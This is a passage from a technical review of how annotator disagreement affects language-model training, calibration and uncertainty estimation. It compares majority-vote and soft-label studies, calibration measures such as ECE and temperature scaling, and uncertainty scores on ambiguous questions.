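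For the remaining disagreements, the builder needs to know why annotators chose their labels. If annotators withdraw their reasons a few weeks later, the votes were probably mistakes. If they had different definitions of "rude" in mind, the builder can define the word in the guidelines and repeat the vote. If they disagree about a fact, an expert can settle it. If they give conflicting reasons and stand by them, the builder should keep all their votes. VariErr's two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, or roughly 20 minutes per item across all four annotators, so few teams could do this for a whole training set. They can still check a sample to see whether majority labels would remove mostly mistakes or mostly defensible answers.

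## Whether models trained on clear cases recognise unclear ones

A team that filters contested messages out of its training data can't predict by arithmetic alone how confident its model will be about them. Some researchers have tested the effect of filtering by changing which examples a model learns from. Others have kept the same examples and changed the labels, which tests the effect of majority votes instead.

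### A thousand contested moral cases

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, ran an early test with ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about everyday morality. To keep the examples clear-cut, they had several workers relabel each one and discarded those with low agreement. Some of the longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of them agreed. They also assumed ordinary circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong in ETHICS, although a firefighter might have had a good reason.

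They then collected about 1,000 long scenarios on which the voters were split, and checked whether models trained on the clear scenarios were less certain about these:

| Model | Accuracy on clear scenarios | Accuracy on clear scenarios chosen to be difficult | AUROC for contested against clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 88.5% | 51.1% | 58% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% | 69% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1% | 59.0% | 56% |

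AUROC here is the chance that a model is less certain about a random contested scenario than about a random clear one, so guessing gives 50%. It doesn't measure how large the difference is. A model that was 99.9% sure about every clear scenario and 99% sure about every contested one would score 100% despite being badly overconfident.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that all three models were poor at telling contested scenarios from clear ones. They did not train a model on contested scenarios, so we can't conclude from their result that training on clear ones caused the problem. A model can also get a low AUROC because it is uncertain about clear scenarios that are hard for it to classify. Many were hard for these models, and BERT-large did barely better than chance on the difficult set.

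### Equal amounts of clear and contested data

*Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison that ETHICS lacks, using 10,753 tweets, each labelled as offensive or not offensive by five trained annotators. Other researchers had reviewed 2,570 of the disputed tweets and attributed only 12 to annotation error, though they judged that another 334 lacked context. Based on their judgements, most of the disagreement seems to be genuine.

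Lu and colleagues made three training sets of 1,800 tweets each, which differed in how clear the tweets were. Annotators agreed unanimously on the tweets in the first set, split four to one on those in the second and three to two on those in the third. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on each set separately, then did the same with Qwen2.5, which has 7 billion. The models learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so even the contested tweets had hard labels.

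To estimate confidence, the researchers had each model answer five times, at five settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are. They took the share of "yes" answers as the model's confidence that a tweet was offensive. The last two columns of the table give the average squared difference between this share and the annotators' share, so lower is better:

| Model and extra training | Accuracy, unanimous tweets | Accuracy, 3–2 tweets | Error in confidence, unanimous tweets | Error in confidence, 3–2 tweets |
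|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, none | 85.2% | 54.1% | 0.135 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3, unanimous tweets | 89.0% | 58.2% | 0.106 | 0.237 |
| Llama 3, 3–2 tweets | 86.5% | 56.3% | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| Qwen2.5, none | 83.4% | 53.0% | 0.154 | 0.238 |
| Qwen2.5, unanimous tweets | 93.0% | 61.2% | 0.070 | 0.231 |
| Qwen2.5, 3–2 tweets | 92.6% | 60.9% | 0.070 | 0.224 |

Both models chose the majority's answer on contested tweets slightly more often when trained on unanimous tweets than when trained on contested ones. This supports the view that clear cases are enough for accuracy. However, training Llama 3 on unanimous tweets did not bring its confidence closer to the annotators' split on contested tweets, whereas training it on contested tweets reduced the error by 27%. The model trained on contested tweets was also 2.5 percentage points less accurate on unanimous tweets than the one trained on unanimous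 tweets.

Results from the second model, Qwen2.5, weaken this finding considerably. Training it on contested tweets reduced the error by only 6%, and training it on unanimous tweets reduced the error by about half as much. Lu and colleagues describe the two sets of results as closely aligned, which is fair for accuracy but not for confidence on contested tweets.

The mixed training sets provide some further evidence. If each mixture contained 1,800 tweets per level of agreement, "unanimous plus 4–1" and "4–1 plus 3–2" were the same size. Replacing the unanimous tweets with contested ones helped both models a little with confidence, lowering the error on contested tweets from 0.223 to 0.198 for Llama 3 and from 0.231 to 0.206 for Qwen2.5. Accuracy on unanimous tweets rose by 1.9 points for Llama 3 and fell by 0.9 for Qwen2.5. The mixture of all three levels gave the best overall accuracy,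 but it was probably also the largest training set, so the variety of tweets may not be the reason.

None of these models came close to matching the annotators. Part of the error comes from the measure, because low temperatures exaggerate a model's preference and five answers give only a rough estimate. A model that internally gave "offensive" a probability of 60% would still have an average error of about 0.06 on tweets with a 60% share. But the lowest error in the table for contested tweets is 0.167, nearly three times as high.

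The low accuracy on contested tweets is less worrying than it looks, because some of the models may be close to the highest score possible. If 60% of people would call a tweet offensive, a three-to-two majority of annotators will match the more popular view only 60% of the time. A model that always predicted the more popular view would therefore score 60% on such tweets. Lu and colleagues instead take scores in this range as a sign that models struggle with ambiguity.

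The researchers also tested well-known assistants with no extra training. GPT-4o was right on 94% of unanimous tweets and 60% of contested ones, and its error in confidence was 0.05 on unanimous tweets and 0.19 on contested ones. This shows that an assistant can be overconfident about contested tweets, but not why, because the researchers didn't vary GPT-4o's training data. When they put one offensive and one inoffensive example in the prompt, the error on contested tweets rose to 0.21 with unanimous examples and 0.20 with contested ones, though two examples are too few to show much about training.

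What Llama 3 learned from fine-tuning on offensive tweets hardly transferred to a different collection of hateful posts. Lu and colleagues found that its accuracy on these posts was 58.9% before fine-tuning and between 59.1% and 59.4% afterwards, whichever set of tweets it had learned from. They interpret the highest figure as evidence for training on four-to-one tweets, but a difference of 0.3 points is weak evidence.

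### Data collected to fool a model

Some datasets are unusually clear-cut because of how researchers collect them. In adversarial data collection, annotators write examples that a particular model gets wrong. A model's error on an ambiguous example may not reveal a weakness, so researchers keep only examples on which several people agree about the right answer.

Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, suspected that this filter leaves a gap in what a model learns. They trained three versions of RoBERTa-large, a language model with a few hundred million parameters, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One version learned from about 943,000 ordinary examples, one from about 163,000 adversarial examples, and one from both. They then tested all three on the ChaosNLI items, each of which has a hundred votes showing how far people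 disagree.

They measured uncertainty with perplexity, which can be thought of as the number of equally likely answers a model is choosing between. It is 1 when the model is certain and 2 when the model is evenly divided between two labels. The adversarial version had a perplexity close to 1 on many more items than the others did, and its perplexity rose less as the annotators' disagreement increased. Its probabilities were also further from the annotators' votes, especially on more ambiguous items. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem, because the three versions did not differ clearly in accuracy at any level of ambiguity.

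Adding the ordinary examples removed the effect. That is encouraging for developers, who usually mix the two kinds of data. It also makes the cause harder to identify, because the ordinary examples outnumbered the adversarial ones by nearly six to one and came from the same two datasets as the test items. Li and Michael accept that a mismatch between training and test data remains a possible explanation, although they point out that it should have lowered accuracy too, and it didn't. The annotators may also have written few ambiguous examples, since examples where the model is obviously wrong are a safer way to fool it.

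The result is consistent with agreement filtering causing overconfidence, but the design can't isolate the filter's effect. A cleaner experiment would start from a single ordinary dataset and replace its contested items with the same number of unanimous ones. Filtering is also not the only source of overconfidence, because the model trained only on ordinary examples was overconfident too, with perplexity that rose more slowly than the annotators' did.

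In a parallel from image classification, Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022) argued that the photographs in standard datasets are unusually clear, because people publish pictures that show their subject well. For their paper, *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, they built a dataset called SQUID-E from 12,000 frames of online videos of events such as weddings and protests. In many of the frames, the event is hard to identify without more context. A close-up of a cake, for instance, might come from a wedding or a birthday party.

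They trained the same kind of image classifier on equal numbers of standard photographs or video frames, with four events to choose from, and repeated this ten times:

| Training images | Accuracy on video frames | Accuracy on standard photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard photographs | 61% | 93% |
| Video frames | 70% | 71% |

Training on ambiguous video frames instead of clear photographs raised accuracy by nine points on other ambiguous frames and lowered it by 22 points on clear photographs. This is some evidence for including unclear images in training, but not for using them alone. Some of the gain must come from learning what video frames look like, because training on frames also helped on frames that people found easy. Where people were at least 80% certain of the event, accuracy was 81% after training on frames and 75% after training on photographs.

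SQUID-E also differs from the editor's message in having an answer key, since the rest of the video settles which event a frame shows. A classifier can therefore score higher by picking up faint clues that people miss, without getting any better at recognising unclear cases. The researchers also compared the classifiers' confidence with people's average certainty in a yes-or-no version of the task. They tried five techniques for making the confidence more realistic, and with every one the classifier trained on video frames was slightly further from people's judgements than the one trained on photographs. These differences were within the variation between runs. Training on ambiguous images improved accuracy on such images but had no measurable effect on how closely the classifiers' confidence matched people's.

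### The same examples with different labels

Experiments that keep the examples fixed involve no filtering and avoid most of these complications. They test the prediction that training on majority votes makes a model more certain than its annotators.

In *Embracing Ambiguity*, Meissner, Thumwanit and colleagues (2021) started with BERT-base, a small language model they had already trained on ordinary inference data with majority labels. They then trained two copies further on 36,200 items with five votes each, using the majority label on each item for one copy and the vote shares for the other. They tested both on ChaosNLI items that neither had seen.

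Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, used pretrained models to turn each text or image into a list of numbers, then trained a small classifier on those numbers. They left the pretrained models unchanged, so any difference between training on hard labels and training on soft labels comes from the classifier. Their three datasets were ChaosNLI, a set of politeness ratings with an average of 6.7 votes per text, and 1,103 photographs selected to include many that people disagree about, with about 50 votes each. They repeated each comparison with ten random starts.

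The first two rows below are from Meissner and colleagues and the rest from Singh and colleagues. Zero in the distance columns means a perfect match with the annotators' votes. The two groups used different measures of distance, so only figures in the same row are comparable:

| Test items | Distance from votes, majority labels | Distance from votes, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
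|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI, photo captions | 0.231 | 0.189 | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| ChaosNLI, mixed texts | 0.302 | 0.262 | 56.6% | 58.1% |
| ChaosNLI, both parts | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Politeness | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Photographs | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

Soft labels brought the models closer to the annotators in every row, with almost no loss of accuracy. The largest loss, 0.4 points on photographs, is well within the variation between runs. The politeness result is the most relevant to messages like the editor's, because it concerns the same kind of judgement. The classifier trained on vote shares picked the majority's answer almost exactly as often as the other classifier, but its probabilities were closer to the split in people's votes.

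The improvements are moderate. Meissner and colleagues report that training on vote shares reduced the distance by 20.5% and 21.7% relative to a model with no further training. Relative to the copy trained on the same items with majority labels, the reductions are 18% and 13%. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%, but the distances in the table give reductions of 13%, 16% and 32%, an average of about 20%.

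A model might also get a lower average distance by becoming a little less certain about everything, so Singh and colleagues checked whether the models were more uncertain on the items that divided people more. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one label and highest when it is spread evenly, and calculated the correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators'. Training on soft labels instead of majority labels raised the correlation from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI and from 0.35 to 0.49 on photographs, so soft labels did help the models find the contested items. But a correlation of 0.28 means that the annotators' disagreement accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the model's uncertainty, so the model was still unsure about many items that people largely agreed on.

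Singh and colleagues chose the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and other settings separately for each type of label. This treats both types fairly, but it means that the labels were not the only thing that differed. Meissner and colleagues kept the settings the same, but their main comparison gives one result per model, with no range over repeated runs, so it is hard to say how much the gains of 0.5 and 1.5 points in accuracy would vary. The basic finding is fairly convincing because two studies with different weaknesses both support it.

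Soft labels can also be badly made. Meissner and colleagues added 55,517 training items on which a single annotator had rated how likely the second sentence was, and converted each rating into shares for the three labels. Most models trained with these items did worse on photo captions than the model with no further training, largely because many of the ratings were close to 0 or 1. Even so, in all six comparisons between models trained on the same items, the one trained on shares matched the votes better than the one trained on single labels. The model trained on shares was also more accurate in four of the comparisons, but less accurate in two.

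Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison, testing 14 training methods on six datasets in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*. Two of the simplest methods, training on soft labels and training on every annotator's answer as a separate example, gave the best results. That both did well is reassuring, because they should give the same result under cross-entropy. More elaborate methods, including some the researchers had designed for the purpose, did less well. The datasets covered English and Arabic and included real requests for legal help that practising lawyers had sorted by area of law, according to MBZUAI's *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026). Disagreement in the legal data comes from specialists with different experience, so the simple methods' advantage isn't confined to quick judgements by crowd workers.

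According to the same account, scores based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common measure of the distance between two distributions, can look misleadingly good. Meissner and colleagues used this measure. The problem may not affect which of two models scores better, but it is a reason to distrust claims that a model is close to human judgements in absolute terms.

### Where soft labels made little difference

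Soft labels don't help with every judgement. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) compares them with hard labels for training a model to identify the regional style and mode of handwriting in images of old manuscripts. On regional style, the model's average distance from an expert's judgement fell from 0.290 with hard labels to about 0.2 with several kinds of soft label. When the researchers repeated the training twice with one kind, the improvement was statistically significant in only one of the repeats. They found no evidence of a difference on mode.

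They also tried label smoothing, a standard technique that takes a small share of the probability (here 10%) from the correct label and spreads it evenly over the categories. This trains a model to be slightly less confident in every prediction. On manuscripts in a transitional regional style, the model's average distance from the expert was 0.264, compared with 0.196 for soft labels. Smoothing was a poor substitute for soft labels, which identify the doubtful manuscripts and the styles they might belong to.

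*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports a similar result for handwritten digits. Earlier work had found that label smoothing does not lower a model's confidence on examples it has learned badly. Soft labels from people did seem to lower a small network's confidence on highly ambiguous digits, although the researchers call this observation preliminary. Both experiments suggest that soft labels work because they contain information about particular items, and not simply because they lower a model's confidence overall.

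### Rewarding a match with the votes

All the experiments on labels so far used ordinary supervised training. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, carried the comparison over to reinforcement learning, which is closer to how developers train assistants. Their model was Qwen2.5-Omni, with 7 billion parameters. It had to write down a probability for each possible label, and its reward depended on how close these probabilities were to the annotators' votes:

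reward = disagreement × (1 − distance from the votes)

The distance ranges from 0 to 1. Disagreement is the entropy of the votes, scaled so that it is 0 when annotators are unanimous and 1 when they are evenly divided among all the labels. If annotators split 60 to 40 on whether the editor's message was rude, the answer "rude 60%, not rude 40%" would have a distance of 0 and receive roughly twice the reward of "rude 100%", which would have a distance of about 0.49.

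For comparison, the researchers trained another copy with a reward for putting high probability on the majority label. They also trained a copy to match the votes without the multiplier for disagreement. The results on ChaosNLI were:

| Training | Distance from votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Reward for the majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Reward for matching the votes | 0.192 | 73.6% |
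| The same, multiplied by disagreement | 0.181 | 76.8% |

The second row is the clearest sign in these experiments that training on majority labels can make a language model worse at representing disagreement. Accuracy rose by almost ten points, but the match with the annotators got worse. Training that rewarded the match instead cut the distance from the annotators by more than half and also improved accuracy.

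These differences are much larger than the ones from supervised training, and the labels probably don't fully explain them. The majority reward directly rewards high confidence. A reward based on the Brier score could have used the same majority labels without encouraging the model to overstate its confidence in them. The comparison therefore changes both the labels and the objective, and the first and third views set out earlier would both predict the result.

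The effect also depended on the dataset. On recordings of emotional speech, which had far fewer votes per item, rewarding the model for matching the votes instead of the majority lowered the distance only from 0.580 to 0.550, and accuracy fell from 48.8% to 48.2%. Even the majority reward improved the match there, since the untrained model's distance was 0.640. On the GoEmotions comments, Wu and colleagues describe the differences in classification performance as moderate. On the mixed texts in ChaosNLI, rewarding the match without the multiplier lowered the macro F1 score, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, from 0.637 to 0.588.

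Wu and colleagues' formulas give reason to doubt their claim that the multiplier makes the model learn more from contested items. In training, the model answers each item several times, and the method subtracts the item's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the spread of the rewards. The multiplier is the same for every answer to an item, so it enlarges the differences and the spread equally and almost cancels out. The exception is an item with unanimous votes, where every answer gets a reward of zero and the model learns nothing. The gain of about three points in accuracy may therefore come from ignoring unanimous items or from variation between runs.

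### Separating filtering from majority voting

To compare the effects of filtering and voting, researchers would need three training sets of the same size, drawn from one source. The first would contain only items with unanimous labels. The second would contain clear and contested items with majority labels, and the third would contain the same items with vote shares. A fourth set, of unanimous items with vote shares, is unnecessary because it would have the same labels as the first. Testing a model trained on each set against fresh votes from a large panel would show how much performance drops when a team removes contested items, and how much more it drops when the team keeps them but records only the majority label.

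Meissner et al. and Singh et al. used small models to measure the difference between the second and third sets. Lu et al. came closest to measuring the effect of removing contested items, but they compared clear tweets with contested ones and did not train on vote shares. The size of the effect differed between their two models. The experiments on adversarial examples and video frames also changed the source of the data.

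The evidence is therefore weakest about the practice that could do the most damage, which is removing unclear messages from the training data. If 60% of people would choose a label, training on majority votes from panels of five should lead a model to give it a probability of about 68%. That error is fairly small, but when a team removes a kind of message, nothing in the training data limits the model's error on it. Model size may matter too, since a larger model could have learned more from pretraining about what people disagree on. The most recent language model these researchers trained, Qwen2.5-Omni from 2025, has 7 billion parameters, which is small compared with the assistants most people now use.

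## What calibration means when people disagree

Many experiments on soft labels measured the distance between a model's probabilities and the annotators' votes. Developers more often report calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy. To calculate accuracy, they must mark each prediction right or wrong, which assumes that every item has one right answer. On contested items, they usually use the majority label as that answer.

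### A faithful model that looks underconfident

Suppose 60% of people would call each of ten messages rude, and all ten have the majority label "rude". A model that gives "rude" a probability of 60% on each message matches people exactly. But its preferred answer matches the majority label every time, so it appears underconfident by 40 percentage points and has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.40. A model that gives "rude" a probability of 100% on each message has an ECE of zero.

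Larger panels also make the faithful model look more underconfident when only the majority label is recorded. With panels of five, the majority label would be "rude" on about 68% of such messages, and the model would appear 8 points underconfident. With panels of 100, the figures are 97% and 37 points.

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argued that any classifier that reproduces people's vote shares should count as perfectly calibrated. They showed that expected calibration error (ECE) fails this test on the photo-caption items in ChaosNLI, which have 100 votes each. An "oracle" that output the vote shares had an ECE of 0.25, even though its top answer always matched the majority label. RoBERTa, a trained model that agreed with the majority 74% of the time, had an ECE of 0.14 and so appeared better calibrated than the oracle. The ChaosNLI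 researchers had chosen these items because annotators disagreed about them, so the problem would be smaller on a typical dataset.

### Temperature scaling

Developers often adjust a model's confidence after training with a method called temperature scaling. They divide the model's raw scores for the labels by a single number, the temperature T, before converting the scores into probabilities. With two labels, this changes the odds as follows:

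new odds = old odds^(1/T)

If a model gives "rude" a probability of 90%, the odds are 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 changes them to 3 to 1, or 75%, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 81 to 1, or 99%. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does too. Developers choose the temperature that minimises cross-entropy on a separate set of labelled items, then apply it to every item. If a model gives the same probabilities for a string of obscenities and for the editor's message, they will still be the same at any temperature.

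*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how temperature scaling affects two kinds of calibration error. One compares the model's answers with majority labels, and the other compares them with the label of a randomly drawn annotator. Against random annotators, the error on the ten messages above is zero for the model with 60% confidence and 0.40 for the model with 100% confidence.

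They began with an artificial dataset of points in three clusters. Two clusters were clear-cut. In the middle one, 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another, so the majority label was always the first. They trained a small network on majority labels and then adjusted its confidence with temperature scaling and two other standard methods, again using majority labels:

| Adjustment | Error against majority labels | Error against random annotators |
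|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

The network was at first underconfident when measured against the majority labels, so the best temperature was 0.62, which raised its confidence to near certainty. If the clusters are equal in size, a model that is certain of the majority label everywhere is off by 30 percentage points on a third of the data, an average error of 10 points.

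The reversal did not occur in their experiments on images and texts. In all eight combinations of dataset and network, temperature scaling with majority labels also reduced the error against random annotators, because the networks had started out overconfident by either measure. Scaling lowered their confidence, but not enough. On ChaosNLI, for example, RoBERTa-large's error fell from 27.79% to 10.55%.

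### Two propositions about the error

Tao and colleagues prove two propositions about this shortfall. The first is that fitting to majority labels gives a lower temperature than fitting to vote shares. The proof assumes a group of contested items that all have the same majority label, and a model that already gives this label a higher probability than its share of the votes. Fitting to majority labels then favours even higher confidence on these items, while fitting to vote shares favours lower confidence. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 51 votes each, one network's best temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with vote shares. The researchers describe their assumption as reasonable accuracy, but it means that the model is more confident than people are.

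According to the second proposition, the error on individual items does not fall, and generally rises, as annotators become more divided. This assumes that the model's confidence does not depend on how divided annotators are, and that the majority's share falls as division increases. For example, a model that is always 95% confident has no error on an item that splits annotators 95/5, an error of 15 percentage points on an 80/20 split, and 35 points on a 60/40 split.

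This result follows almost directly from the assumption of constant confidence. Tao and colleagues suggest that it would still hold if models were less confident on contested items, but a model that was 95%, 80% and 60% confident on those three items would have no error. The measurements are better evidence than the proof. The error after temperature scaling rose with disagreement in all three combinations of dataset and network that the researchers plotted.

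### Calibrating to annotators instead of the majority

The simplest remedy is to choose the temperature using vote shares or individual votes. Tao and colleagues also tested Dirichlet-Soft, a more flexible method that learns from vote shares and can adjust each label's score using the scores for all the others. They propose LS-TS for teams that have only majority labels. It estimates disagreement from the average probability the model gives the majority label. If that average is 80%, LS-TS takes 20% of the target probability and spreads it evenly over all the labels before choosing a temperature.

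The table gives the error against random annotators for five of the eight combinations:

| Dataset and network | No adjustment | Temperature, majority labels | Temperature, one random vote per item | Dirichlet-Soft | LS-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.45% | 1.25% | 1.57% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-large | 27.79% | 10.55% | 2.82% | 2.57% | 4.16% |
| ISIC 2019 (skin images), EfficientNet-B4 | 25.87% | 18.72% | 10.09% | 8.35% | 9.34% |
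| ISIC 2019 (skin images), ViT-S/16 | 21.28% | 17.04% | 7.47% | 6.32% | 15.49% |
| DermaMNIST (skin images), ResNet-18 | 34.56% | 22.25% | 5.07% | 3.94% | 5.05% |

Compared with ordinary temperature scaling, Dirichlet-Soft reduced the error by 55–87% across the eight combinations, and LS-TS reduced it by 9–77%. LS-TS did worst with one of the skin-image networks, whose uncertainty poorly predicted disagreement between people. The flexibility of Dirichlet-Soft's adjustment did not help by itself. When the researchers fitted the same kind of adjustment to majority labels, the error on ChaosNLI was 11.55%, slightly worse than with a single temperature.

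One random vote per item worked about as well as full vote shares; the results differed by less than 0.6 points in every combination. This fits the earlier arithmetic on single votes, if the annotators are chosen at random. The finding applies only to the adjustment after training, which for temperature scaling means estimating one number.

The results for skin images are weaker evidence because those datasets have no individual votes. The researchers simulated dermatologists who confuse one diagnosis with another at typical rates, so every image with the same consensus diagnosis had the same chance of a dissenting vote, however clear the image was. None of the eight networks was a chat assistant.

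### What an average can hide

Comparing answers with random annotators gives a better answer key, but ECE still averages over items on which the model is similarly confident. Imagine equal numbers of obscene messages, which everyone calls rude, and messages like the editor's, which 60% of people call rude. All of them have the majority label "rude". Three models would score as follows:

| Probability of "rude" on obscene messages | Probability of "rude" on contested messages | ECE against majority labels | ECE against random annotators | Average distance from the votes, item by item |
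|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The model in the last row has a perfect score against random annotators, even though it gives the same answer to a string of obscenities as to the editor's question. Only the item-by-item distance ranks the first model best.

Baan and colleagues propose measuring the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' votes. With two labels, this is the difference between the model's probability for a label and the share of annotators who chose it. They also compare how the model and the annotators rank the labels, and how uncertain each is. On ChaosNLI, temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE against majority labels from 0.14 to 0.03, but the model's average distance from the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

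After scaling, the model's average confidence must have been within three points of its 74% accuracy. The annotators' most popular answer received 75% of the votes on average, so the model's overall confidence was about right, but it was often confident about the wrong items or the wrong labels. Scaling also reduced the number of items on which the model matched the votes almost exactly. For comparison, the researchers drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and used each label's share of them as a prediction. These predictions were much closer to the full vote than those of either version of RoBERTa.

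Matching the votes on every item would show only that a model can predict a panel's votes. A model can get a perfect score by repeating a mistake the panel shares, as on the ChaosNLI item about hospital beds, or by matching a panel that includes few members of the group a joke is about. The score also doesn't depend on how the model reached its prediction. Two models might both give 60% on the editor's message, one because "actually" can sound like an accusation and the history between the editors is unknown, and the other because of the sentence's length.

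A low calibration error is still useful to someone who has to act on many predictions. They can rely on the model's confidence on average, provided that the test labels came from the right people. A low error does not show that the model judged any particular message sensibly.

### Ignorance and ambiguity

A model may be 60% sure that 1,763 is prime, because it has failed to find the factors. It may also be 60% sure that the editor's message is rude, because people would disagree about it. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty that comes from the question or the data aleatoric. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Answers to Interpretations* that a model that lacks knowledge might use a tool or hedge its answer, whereas a model faced with "Who won the championship in 2024?" should ask which championship the user means.

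Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, build on a formula that divides a model's uncertainty into two parts:

total uncertainty = uncertainty removed by clarifying the input + average uncertainty that remains

Suppose that the two Wikipedia editors are equally likely to be friends or to be quarrelling. A model gives "rude" a probability of 30% if they are friends and 90% if they are quarrelling, so it gives 60% without this information. Its total uncertainty, measured by entropy, is then 0.97 bits, where an even split between two answers would be 1 bit. Adding the missing context reduces the entropy to 0.88 bits if they are friends and 0.47 bits if they are quarrelling, an average of 0.68 bits. The missing context therefore accounts for about 0.30 bits, or 30% of the total.

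People who know the whole history may still disagree, so the remaining 70% is not necessarily ignorance. Nahum and colleagues explicitly exclude fully specified questions that have several valid answers. The formula is therefore better suited to finding missing context than to separating a model's ignorance from differences in people's values.

Lee and colleagues trace the first part of the uncertainty to particular phrases. In their example, a man in a suit walks into "the bank", and a user asks whether he went there to make a deposit. The man may be a customer or a robber, and the bank may be a financial institution or a riverbank. Learning that he is a bank robber also rules out the riverbank, so the value of clarifying one phrase depends on what the user has already clarified. They therefore average each phrase's contribution over every possible order of clarification. This average is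 the phrase's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

### Uncertainty scores on ambiguous questions

Most methods for detecting doubtful answers produce a single score. Some use the probability the model gave to its own words, others sample several answers and check whether they agree, and hybrid methods combine the two. The simplest approach is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues tested 16 such scores on five models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to GPT-4.1.

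A language model drafted 539 sets of three related questions, and people checked them. One question in each set had a single right answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," had more than one right answer. The third was the single-answer question with a key detail removed, so that nobody could answer it without asking for clarification.

The measure of success is the prediction rejection ratio. It shows how much the remaining answers improve when one discards the most uncertain ones first. Perfect ordering scores 1 and random ordering 0. These are averages over the five models:

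| Uncertainty score | Single-answer questions | Questions with several valid answers | Single-answer and underspecified questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy (spread of meanings among sampled answers) | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density (a hybrid) | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

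All 16 uncertainty scores did worse when some questions did not have a single right answer. They were too high on questions with several valid answers and too low on underspecified ones. If a model knows two valid answers and is equally likely to give either, each has a probability of only 50% and repeated answers disagree, although the model is never wrong. On underspecified questions, the models almost never asked for clarification. They tended to settle on one interpretation and answer it consistently, and their uncertainty was lower than on questions they got wrong. A low score can therefore mean that the model has overlooked the ambiguity.

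Goloburda and colleagues counted any direct answer to an underspecified question as wrong. This is strict, since a good guess at what the user meant is sometimes helpful. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and might notice missing details more often.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, took the more lenient approach of accepting any valid answer to an ambiguous question. They found that uncertainty scores tracked errors well on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. For example, an error predictor based on semantic entropy estimated a 73.8% chance that a model's answer about how many levels Pac-Man has was wrong. Both 256 and 21 are valid answers, depending on whether one counts all levels or only those before the difficulty stops rising.

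They then added a prediction of whether each question was ambiguous. For the Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, one version of this raised the rejection ratio for semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous and unambiguous questions. The gain was smaller, from 0.555 to 0.571, when the error predictor already used all six uncertainty scores they studied. The researchers chose their settings using the same questions they used for these results, so the figures may be somewhat too high.

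Ambiguity may not explain the whole gain. Using the correct ambiguity labels instead of the predicted ones raised the ratio for semantic entropy only to 0.471. On a trivia dataset, one weak uncertainty score improved from 0.204 to 0.568 with predicted labels but not at all with the reference labels, which a language model had generated. Staliūnaitė and colleagues think a graded probability of ambiguity is more informative than a yes-or-no label. Another possible explanation is that their ambiguity predictor, which also uses the model's internal representations, detects signs of error unrelated to ambiguity.

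Ambiguity is also hard to detect. The predictor's AUROC for telling ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones was between 0.69 and 0.73 on AmbigQA and about 0.62 on the trivia questions. Nahum and colleagues' method lists possible clarifications of a question, groups those with the same meaning and measures how many distinct interpretations there are. It doesn't generate answers, because gaps in what a model has learned could hide the ambiguity. For the question "When did the series The Office end?", a model that has learned about only the American version might give the same final year for the British one. Across three benchmarks, the method's average AUROC was 0.633, compared with 0.609 for methods that compare answers. It also needs less computation, but both approaches are only modestly better than guessing.

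### Abstaining when the crowd is divided

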